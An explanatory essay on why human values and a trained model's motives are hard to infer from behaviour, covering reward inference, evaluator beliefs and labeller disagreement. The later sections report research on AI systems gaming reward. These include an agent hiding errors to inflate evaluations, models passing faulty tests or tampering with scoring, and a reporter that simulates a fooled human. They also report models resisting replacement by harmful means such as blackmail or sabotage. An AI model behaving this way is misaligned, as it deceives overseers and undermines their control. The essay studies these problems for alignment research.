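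He argues that the reason to infer an expert's goal is to do better than the expert, since a helper could match the expert by imitation alone. To do better, the helper has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person repeats all of that person's mistakes, so improving accuracy doesn't identify them.

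Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that the question always has an answer, since human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He judges, but does not prove, that a model of human error would be as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

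He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour without solving this problem. Seven years after Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Dragan described a situation much like that in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A decade earlier, she had worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it lacked the information that people cared about the cards. Language models now have this information. But Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said that developers had no reliable way to turn such information into a training target. In one of her examples, a model answered a moral question with "no" when it also had to give an explanation, and with "yes" when it did not.

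### How wrong a behavioural model may be

An approximately correct behavioural model might still be good enough. Suppose the observer assumes the model f while the person actually follows g. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees g(R*) and infers some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which differences between f and g are harmless under two standards. The first requires R to have the same best policies as R*, and the second, stricter standard requires R to rank all policies in the same order as R*.

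| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong noise level |

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. Suppose Clara has a 10% chance of winning if she takes the pawn and a 50% chance if she declines it, and a win is worth 1. Declining is then better by 0.4. If she is careless and declines only 55% of the time, an observer who assumes standard noise correctly infers that declining is better, but by 0.2 instead of 0.4.

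She actually takes the pawn 90% of the time, so the same observer infers that taking it is better by log 9, or about 2.2. A systematic error like this can make a preference look like its opposite, rather than just weaker, as random errors do.

All three models fail both standards if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors of this kind would still give similar policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) tested this with a measure of distance between rewards. The measure ignores scale, potential shaping and redistribution, and runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate found that, for the noisily rational and maximum-entropy models, an error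 is tolerable exactly if the person behaves as the model predicts for some slightly different reward.

An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can break this rule. Skalse and Abate prove that no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards after standardisation. For example, the traveller gets 1 for leaving town A and nothing for going through B, so with the true discount factor of 0.9, the trip through A is worth 0.9. An observer who believes the factor is 0.89 might settle on a reward of 89.9 for reaching A and −100 for leaving it, which fits perfectly because 89.9 − 0.89 × 100 = 0.9. But with the true factor, this reward makes the trip through A worth −0.1, so B looks better.

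As with redistribution, this much damage requires extreme payoffs. If the observer knows that every payoff lies between −1 and 1, the same error changes the comparison between A and B by at most 0.02. An algorithm that prefers small rewards would also avoid the bad solution. The theorem therefore shows that successful inference isn't guaranteed, but not that inference will usually fail. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then lie within those limits. Errors in the transition probabilities have the same effect, through redistribution instead of shaping.

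Small errors in the observed policy can be worse still. Under standard noise, a walker chooses a view 50.025% of the time if it is worth 0.001 to them, and 49.975% of the time if it is worth −0.001. The two rewards are opposites, at distance 1, but the policies are almost the same. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because shaping terms can make up nearly all of that size. Confusing these two walkers does little harm if they really are almost indifferent, but the same mistake could do a lot of harm to a patient who chooses almost at random between two treatments because the difference is hard to understand.

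The observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. In tournament chess, a player who deliberately touches one of their own pieces has to move it if it has a legal move. Suppose Clara picks up her queen to move it and only then notices that every move loses it. An observer who did not know the rule might conclude from her move that she wanted to lose the queen. According to Skalse and Abate, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) showed that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

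### Impatience as a taste or a mistake

Nearly all of these models assume that people discount exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home gives 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth

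−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start, so it beats going home. After buying the membership, though, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Every form of discounting except the exponential can produce such reversals, and Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with them.

| Type of agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to its first plan | Buys the membership and exercises |
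| Naive | Makes a new plan at each step and expects to keep it | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Foresees its own change of mind | Goes home at once |

An observer who assumed that the naive agent chooses perfectly and discounts exponentially would conclude that it likes paying for memberships, because it would otherwise have no reason to buy one and leave.

The reward remains ambiguous even when we know exactly how the agent discounts. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of noisy naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward only up to a counterpart of potential shaping, which again leaves one free number per state. This ambiguity matters when someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount function to work out what would be best.

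Two travellers with k = 1 give half weight to a reward one step away. One gets a reward of 1 for leaving A, and the other gets 0.5 for reaching A. Both get 0.7 for reaching B. At home, each values the trip through A at 0.5 and the trip through B at 0.7, so they make the same choices. A patient adviser who discounts by 0.9 per step would value the first traveller's trip through A at 0.9 and send that traveller to A, but would send the second to B. The adviser cannot tell from their behaviour which traveller is which. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises for every reward, in any environment of limited length where actions affect what happens next, whenever the adviser and the agent weigh the next step differently.

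This matters only if the traveller's impatience is a mistake, because the adviser then has to correct for it and needs the missing information. If the impatience is part of what the traveller wants, the adviser should use the traveller's own discounting, and the same trip is best under both rewards. The adviser cannot tell from behaviour which is true, and so needs a normative assumption here as well.

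### Learning people's biases from data

Skalse and Abate review attempts to write better models of human bias and attempts to learn them. Orsini and colleagues (2021) found detectable differences between human behaviour and data simulated with the standard models, so those models are wrong in practice as well as in principle. Chan and colleagues (2021) ran inference with many models from psychology. They confirmed that a wrong model can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that the errors shrink as the model improves, which the worst-case theorems do not guarantee.

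According to an editor's note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, machine learning cannot learn biases and rewards together "without more assumptions." One such assumption is that people plan the same way across tasks. Researchers can then learn a model of how people plan from tasks with known goals and use it to infer unknown goals. If Clara takes the poisoned pawn 90% of the time even when someone pays her to win, taking it in an ordinary game is not evidence that she wants to lose. Another assumption is that people are close to noisily rational. Researchers can then start with a noisily rational model and change it only as far as the data require. Armstrong and Mindermann considered an early attempt of this kind promising. Shah and colleagues (2019), who learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, concluded that the approach faces significant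 practical difficulties.

A more cautious approach is to keep a probability for every candidate reward instead of settling on one. Dragan recommends this for features that happen to occur together in the data, because the probabilities then reflect that the learner cannot tell them apart. She adds that this approach does not help if people's feedback is systematically biased. Her example is an addict who would like to quit but approves, in the moment, of whatever feeds the addiction.

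Suppose a learner considers two reward functions equally likely. In the first, smoking a cigarette is worth 1 more than declining it, and in the second it is worth 1 less. The learner assumes that people choose noisily rationally, so each cigarette the person accepts multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward function by e, and each refusal divides them by e. If a smoker who wants to quit accepts 73 of 100 cigarettes, the learner's odds that this person wants to smoke reach e⁴⁶, or about 10²⁰ to 1.

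## Feedback that depends on what the learner cannot see

The smoker's choices misled the learner even though the smoker knew exactly what a cigarette was. Sensible choices can also mislead a learner who does not know what the person choosing believes.

### Belief multiplied by value

Suppose Dora and Emil are each offered a ticket for a taxi ride tomorrow, valid only if it rains. Dora thinks the probability of rain is 0.5, and a ride is worth 2 to her in any weather. Emil thinks the probability is only 0.25, but he hates getting wet, so a ride in the rain is worth 4 to him. The ticket is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to Dora and 0.25 × 4 = 1 to Emil. If a ride in dry weather is worth 4/3 to Emil, a ticket valid only in dry weather is also worth 1 to both of them. An observer then cannot distinguish Dora from Emil by their choices between such tickets.

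In general, the expected value of an option f is

Σ p(s) u(s, f(s)),

where p(s) is the probability of state s and u(s, x) is the value of outcome x in that state. Choices depend only on the products of the two. Someone with different probabilities q(s), none of them zero, makes exactly the same choices if their values are p(s)u(s, x)/q(s). Economists call a utility function like Emil's state-dependent, because the value of an outcome varies with the state.

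Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices. These probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same value in every state. Emil's and Dora's choices both meet Savage's conditions, so an observer using this method would wrongly conclude that Emil thinks rain is 50% likely. Robert Aumann raised this problem in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man may prefer a bet on her survival to an equally likely bet on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him without her.

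Watching people respond to new evidence does not help. If a dark sky is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, seeing one doubles the weight of rain relative to dry weather for both Dora and Emil, so their choices still match. The observer needs separate information about beliefs or about values. For example, if Dora and Emil both trust a forecaster who puts the probability of rain at 0.5, the rain ticket is still worth 1 to Dora but is now worth 2 to Emil.

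In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed using the choices people say they would make if the states had given probabilities, which relies on answers to hypothetical questions. Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence which state occurs. If the husband and the observer agree on how much a better surgeon would improve the wife's chances, the amount he would pay for that surgeon shows how much he values her survival. One can also assume that some prize is equally valuable in every state, but bets alone cannot test that assumption.

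### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When people judge an AI's behaviour, their approval also depends on both their beliefs and their values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the example of an AI that was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. They wanted the AI to grasp the ball and thought it had, but their approval rewarded it for only appearing to.

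Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what such feedback reveals. Their evaluator compares records of an agent's behaviour, such as log files, without seeing the full trajectories. For each log o, the evaluator assigns a probability B(o, ξ) to every trajectory ξ that might have produced it. These probabilities form the belief matrix B, with one row per log and one column per trajectory. The evaluator's estimate of the return behind a log is the average

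(BG)(o) = Σ B(o, ξ) G(ξ),

where G is the true return. Choices between logs follow the Bradley-Terry model with these estimates in place of returns, so unlimited comparisons determine the estimates up to a constant.

In one of their examples, an agent installs a driver for a reward of 1 and may then try to install a second program. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case failure subtracts 6 and leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. Suppose the second installation works half the time, and that an evaluator who sees that log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or hid a failure.

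| Agent's plan | True average return | Average of the evaluator's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Developers who mistake the estimates for true returns will train the agent to hide errors unless the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6. Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation, in which the agent scores better by making the evaluator overestimate its return more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up some true return to stop the evaluator from underestimating its performance. Lang and colleagues prove that if each trajectory always produces the same log, a policy with the highest estimated return but not the highest true return must have at least one of these faults, compared with a policy that has the highest true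 return but a lower estimated one.

### What remains ambiguous when the beliefs are known

Now suppose the developers know B exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function fits all the comparisons if and only if it has the form

G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must be a sum of rewards for the individual states in a trajectory, and BG′ must be zero. The second condition means that for every log, G′ averages to zero over the trajectories that the evaluator thinks might lie behind it. Potential shaping typically changes all returns by the same constant, but G′ can change which policy is best.

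In the example of the agent that can hide errors, the feedback does not identify the true rewards. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only the average of their rewards, which is 10. Both true rewards are 10, but rewards of 0 for success with error messages on and 20 for success with them off would fit the feedback equally well. Under these alternative rewards, the average return is 8 for hiding errors and −1.5 for showing them. An agent trained on these rewards would therefore hide errors, even though the developers had modelled the evaluator correctly.

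In an identifiable case, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. Suppose Python is worth 1 and the evaluator assigns a 10% probability to the silent success. Setting the return for doing nothing to 0 fixes the constant.

| Log | Possible explanations | Evaluator's estimate |
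|---|---|---|
| Empty | The agent did nothing | 0 |
| NumPy error only | It tried NumPy without Python | −1 |
| Python installed, then NumPy error | It installed Python, then failed | 0 |
| Python installed | It stopped there, or also installed NumPy | 1.5 |

Comparing the top two rows shows that a NumPy failure lowers the return by 1. Installing Python and then failing has a return of 0, so installing Python and stopping must have a return of 1. If G is the return for installing both, the last estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × G = 1.5, which gives G = 6. This works because a failure lowers the return by the same amount with or without Python, which must be true if returns are sums of rewards for states.

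The result still depends on the assumed belief. Developers who thought the evaluator gave the silent success a 20% probability would infer a return of 3.5 instead of 6, because 0.2 × 2.5 equals 0.1 × 5. However, Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in B causes only a small error in the returns.

Lang and colleagues also compared the two approaches in four simulated cases. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the case where this training failed and in one where it succeeded, and they attributed that success to luck.

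### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and Forré assume that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, because people do not form a probability for every possible sequence of states. Each trajectory has a list of true features, and each observation gives the evaluator a list of believed features. The return is a weighted sum of the true features, and the evaluator's rating applies the same weights to the believed features. If developers know both lists, only the weights are unknown.

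Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete if all weights that fit the ratings give the same returns. This holds whenever the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the believed features of the rated observations.

Suppose a child rates four stories, and four features matter.

| Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
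| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The second and fourth ratings together give weights of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict the child's opinion of any other story with known features. If the developers already knew that the weights on scariness and moral lessons were exact opposites, they would not need the child's rating of the scary story.

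The model is incomplete if the evaluator overlooks something important. Suppose one of four rated pieces of code contains a security vulnerability that the evaluator misses, and the others contain none. Vulnerabilities are then never among the features the evaluator believes the code has, so their weight could be anything, and a learner might even reward them. Adding a piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. If this code otherwise looks the same as the code with the overlooked vulnerability, and the evaluator rates it −7 and the other 3, a vulnerability has a weight of −10. The developers can then correct the rating of 3 to −7, but only if they know that the evaluator missed the vulnerability, so someone or something has to see more than the evaluator does.

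Developers will rarely know the believed features exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is good enough if it is complete and can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so completeness is harder to achieve. They tentatively propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. This would work if human concepts and beliefs were weighted sums of those representations.

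### A truthful reporter and a simulated human

The evaluator could also ask the AI what happened. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why this is difficult in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Developers use cases that people have labelled to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal state.

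One reporter that fits these labels is the direct translator, which reports what the AI knows to be true. Another is the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that answer.

| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, cameras working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, cameras working | No | No | No |
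| Diamond stolen, photograph of it taped over the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

If people label only the situations they understand, both reporters are right every time. Adding situations of the last kind favours the simulator, because it then fits the labels better than the translator. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator.

| Proposal | Reason it might work | Objection |
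|---|---|---|
| Use better-informed labellers, with more sensors or help from AI | They detect more tricks | The reporter can simulate a better-informed person |
| Prefer simple reporters | The AI already knows the answer, so the reporter only has to find it | Translating unfamiliar concepts may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Prefer fast reporters | Simulating a person's reasoning takes time | Translation may take longer, and the simulator may find shortcuts |
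| Require related answers to be consistent | A fooled person's beliefs may conflict | A simulator can imitate someone with consistent false beliefs |
| Penalise reliance on what the cameras show | The simulator needs the footage | It may be able to reconstruct the footage from other information |

Better-informed labellers still help, because the two reporters can then differ only in situations that even those labellers misjudge. Giving labellers full information is expensive, though, and Lang and colleagues mention that a few fully informed labels could be combined with many cheap ones.

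Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible AI for which it would fail. Their objections show that these methods are not guaranteed to work, but don't establish how often they would fail in practice. Lang and colleagues still considered the problem unsolved in 2024. With a truthful reporter, developers would not have to model the evaluator's beliefs, but they would have to understand the AI's beliefs and translate them into human concepts.

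### Labellers who want different things

Learners often don't know who gave a label either. Suppose answer A is worth 1 more than answer B to 55% of people and 10 less to the other 45%. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, 55% of the labels favour A. But choosing A over B changes average welfare by

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 10 = −3.95.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, the criterion they applied or a passing mood. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most users are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students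 who need the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if it has unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a separate score for every answer. An answer's Borda count, a well-known voting rule, is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other answers it could be compared with. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), direct preference optimisation follows the same rule.

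As a result, the ranking of A and B can change when a third answer is added, such as an answer C that everyone likes less than B but that the 45% still prefer to A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model now prefers B to A, and B happens to have the higher average welfare. Suppose instead that the 55% value A 10 more than B, the 45% value A only 1 less than B, and C is slightly worse than B for everyone. The labels would be the same, so the model would still prefer B, even though A now has the highest average value and beats both other answers by a majority. No algorithm that uses only these labels can get both cases right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons do not always reveal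 which answer is better on average. They also show that, under mild conditions, the Borda count ranks the answers correctly if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each.

Labellers can exploit the rule. If the 55% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 45% and A comes first. The result also depends on which answers happen to be sampled, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and C might just be a slightly worse wording of B. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, which requires developers to decide which answers count as close.

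### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where people had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward models' input did not include which criterion applied. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

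| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Standard | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, ordinary use | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Range of scores, cautious use | Both | 13% | 66% |

Cautious use means judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises answers that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. The improvement came from the caution, since without it the same model did worse than the standard one. Caution suits safety, but it would also penalise an answer that most people love and a few dislike.

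A wide range does not show why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in two-way labels comes from lasting differences between people, from ties that a forced choice conceals, or from both. A 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares, or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Allowing people to answer "about the same" would distinguish these cases. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that two-way labels can mix the preferences of different groups in ways that cannot be separated without further assumptions. They therefore propose asking each person to rank at least three answers.

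### What identities and richer labels add

If labellers make mistakes, the frequencies contain some information about how strong their preferences are. With standard Bradley-Terry noise, the 55% who gain 1 from A would choose it 73% of the time, and the 45% who lose 10 would almost never choose it, so only 40% of labels would favour A. But 40% of labels would also favour A if everyone preferred B by just 0.4. Halpern and colleagues explain that, even with only two answers, choice frequencies cannot reliably show which is better on average unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in value.

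Gölz and colleagues bound how much average welfare can be lost by choosing the answer with the highest Borda count. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistently labellers choose. In the worst case, the best possible average welfare is larger than that answer's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². With one anonymous comparison per person, no method can guarantee a factor much below β/2 when β is large. The worst-case loss is therefore larger when labellers are more consistent, because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

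Linking two labels from the same person adds information that no number of unlinked labels can. Suppose that in one population, half of the labellers like long, formal answers and the rest like short, informal ones. In a second population, tastes for length and formality are unrelated, so there are four equal groups. If everyone cares equally about length and formality, any single comparison splits both populations evenly, because every labeller has a counterpart with exactly opposite tastes. But if each person answers one question about length and one about formality, everyone in the first population who prefers the long answer also prefers the formal one, while only half do in the second.

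*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves a general version for people who judge answers by a weighted sum of known features. One comparison per person determines the average of everyone's weights, but not how the weights vary together. Two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution. One is enough for the average because the paper rescales each person's weight vector to the same length, which treats everyone as caring equally strongly. It is not enough when some people gain 1 and others lose 10.

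Halpern and colleagues describe two other sources of information. In a model studied by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, asking people to pick the best of three answers instead of two makes the distribution of preferences essentially identifiable, if that distribution meets certain structural conditions. Response times can indicate how strong a preference is, although using them worked poorly in the reward-model experiments of Kaufmann and colleagues.

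Developers who have only anonymous comparisons can still try to represent the disagreement without finding its source. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward functions so that, for each pair of answers, the share of functions preferring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. They prove that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε is enough for a mean squared error of ε. These functions need not correspond to real groups. In the example with length and formality, two reward functions with opposite preferences would match the split on each individual comparison in both populations.

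Even a complete record of each person's choices would not show whose preferences are stronger. If the strength of a labeller's preferences and the noise in their choices both doubled, they would choose the same way as before, so the record cannot distinguish someone who answers carefully from someone who cares a great deal. To add up welfare across people, developers must assume something about how noisy each person's choices are, or choose a common scale.

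## A trained model's own objective: different motives, the same training behaviour

Even if developers knew exactly what people want and rewarded a model for it, they would still have to find out which objective the model had learned to pursue. Training changes a network according to how it behaves, and several objectives can produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. Those objectives may lead to different behaviour once the model is in use.

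Here, a model has the motive X if it tends to choose actions that it predicts will bring about X. This describes a pattern in the model's choices and does not imply that the model has feelings or that some part of the network stores the motive.

### Skills that transfer and goals that do not

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs from left to right, jumping over obstacles. They rewarded the agent only for touching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" therefore required the same moves in every training level, however many the computer generated. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles, but it often passed the coin and ran on to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept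 its skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

The agent ignored the coin less often if the researchers had also moved it in a small share of the training levels. Those levels distinguish seeking the coin from heading for the end of the level, but the difference in average reward can be small. Suppose the coin is worth 1, its position is random in 2% of levels, and an agent that heads for the end touches it by accident in half of those. That agent earns an average of 0.99 per level, only 0.01 less than an agent that seeks the coin.

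Unlike the CoinRun agent, which had no information about being trained, language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train and test them. This makes further motives possible, such as earning reward for its own sake.

### Motives that earn the same reward

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update moves the network's weights θ in proportion to

G ∇ log π(a|s),

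where the gradient ∇ shows which change in the weights would make the chosen action more likely, and G is the return that followed. G depends on what the model did and on how the developers scored it. Two models that act alike for different reasons get the same G.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that lead to behaviour that earns nearly the highest reward. A model may seek reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as remaining in use. It may have some other long-term aim and seek reward because a model that scores well gains influence later. Or it may have a mix of narrower motives that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour in training. A fourth possibility is that the model has the intended goal.

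Suppose a model writes programs, and its reward is the share of tests that each program passes. One test in fifty is faulty because its expected output is wrong.

| Motive | Response to a faulty test | Reward | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | Gives the incorrect output | 100% | Does whatever it expects would score well, and might tamper with the scoring |
| Later influence | Gives the incorrect output | 100% | Works towards its long-term aim when it sees an opportunity |
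| Patchwork, such as "make tests pass" and "write tidy code" | Gives the incorrect output | 100% | Keeps its habits, with unclear results on unfamiliar tasks |
| Writing the program the user needs | Gives the correct output | 98% | Writes the program the user needs |

If the developers repair the tests, the intended goal earns 100% too, but so do the other three. An accurate reward therefore adds the intended goal to the equivalence class without removing anything from it. Developers can instead change the instructions. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it may pass the tests by any means. A model that simply follows instructions then earns close to full marks, and Redwood Research mentions the technique as a way to keep well-meant motives competitive.

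Within the first family, a model could care about the reward for the whole task or only about the return that follows its current action. Language models often get a single reward at the end of a task, in which case the two quantities are equal at every step if there is no discounting. They can differ if rewards arrive during the task. For example, an action that brings a reward of 1.05 one step later adds more to the total than an action that brings 1 now, but with a discount factor of 0.9 its return is only 0.945. According to Redwood Research, a model that cares only about its current action may be less dangerous, because it has less reason to cooperate with its later actions in a plan to seize control.

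An experiment can separate some of these motives. Developers put the model in an isolated environment, give it real control over its own reward, and truthfully tell it so. A model that seeks reward on the current task should set the reward to its maximum. A model that seeks to remain in use should decline, because the developers might withdraw it if it accepted. A model with the intended goal should also decline, so at least these two motives remain indistinguishable. The experiment also works only if the model believes the offer. Redwood Research warns that developers who train a model until it passes may only teach it to distrust such offers, or may favour a motive that the experiment cannot detect.

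### What might favour one motive over another

The gradient depends on the network's internal workings, so training can favour one motive over another even when both earn the same reward. There are several arguments about which motive it favours.

A single goal that applies everywhere, such as "get reward", might take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits. It also helps in an unfamiliar task, because the model can work out what would score well before it has a habit that fits. Training on many different tasks should therefore weaken a reliance on separate habits. If training uses only a handful of scoring methods, however, it may never include the cases those habits don't cover.

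Almost any long-term aim gives a model a reason to score well now, so many such aims are compatible with the same training behaviour. But their number is weak evidence of how often training produces them unless one also knows which goals neural networks learn easily. A model with a long-term aim also has to work out that reward serves this aim, and be ready to give up reward when it does not. If training never requires that extra reasoning, the model may lose it and seek reward directly. Limits on computation could even favour habits that require no reasoning about reward at all.

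An observer might use simplicity to choose among explanations of what Clara the chess player wanted. With a neural network, simplicity may also affect which solutions training finds, and researchers can study that by training more networks. So far the arguments about which solutions training favours conflict, and none shows how strong each tendency is.

A model's motives also depend on where its training starts. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, and its later behaviour stays close to what it learned then unless reinforcement learning changes it. Many current models never learn some of the cheats that would have raised their reward, because they never try them. Reward therefore makes some motives more likely but doesn't rule out motives that score slightly less, including the one developers intended.

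The argument makes the simplifying assumption that developers run reinforcement learning once and then release the model. In practice, they inspect the model, change the training and try again. This can remove motives that show up in tests, but it can also favour motives that make a model look good to its inspectors. Chance events early in training may also matter. For example, if a crude cheat is detected early on, the model may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. A model's aims may also change after training, through reflection or through memories that many copies share. Redwood Research does not expect real models to match any of its types exactly, and considers it far from certain that reward-seeking models will arise.

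### Teaching a model the reasons for its behaviour

Developers can try to influence which motive a model learns by telling it why it should behave a certain way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with training conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things or merely for certain cheeses.

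One experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that had not yet learned to hold conversations. The first copy trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the second on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. Both then trained on the same conversations about cheese. The first model then preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations were compatible with several values, and the documents changed which one each model learned from them. The documents had a weaker effect without the conversations.

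The same group applied the method to a more serious problem. In their tests, a model handles a company's email, learns that the company may replace it, and has an opportunity to prevent this by harmful means. The table gives the share of tests in which each of two models took it.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
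| Documents explaining the principles, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

With much more data, Qwen3-32B did about as well when trained only on examples with reasoning. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the amount of data needed in some cases, though both methods' results were so close to zero that these tests could no longer distinguish them.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran related experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. They started with a model that misbehaved in 22% of tests involving blackmail, sabotage and false accusations. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. The explanations were in the visible answers, not in private reasoning.

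Training on cases like the tests improved scores on those tests, but not on separate automated audits of the model's behaviour. The tests therefore became weaker evidence of good behaviour in other situations, much as an agent's success on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end could not show what it would do when the coin was somewhere else.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations are quite unlike tests in which the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act, but they matched the best result of the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much data. They also improved results on a broader audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, the misbehaviour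 rate was 19%.

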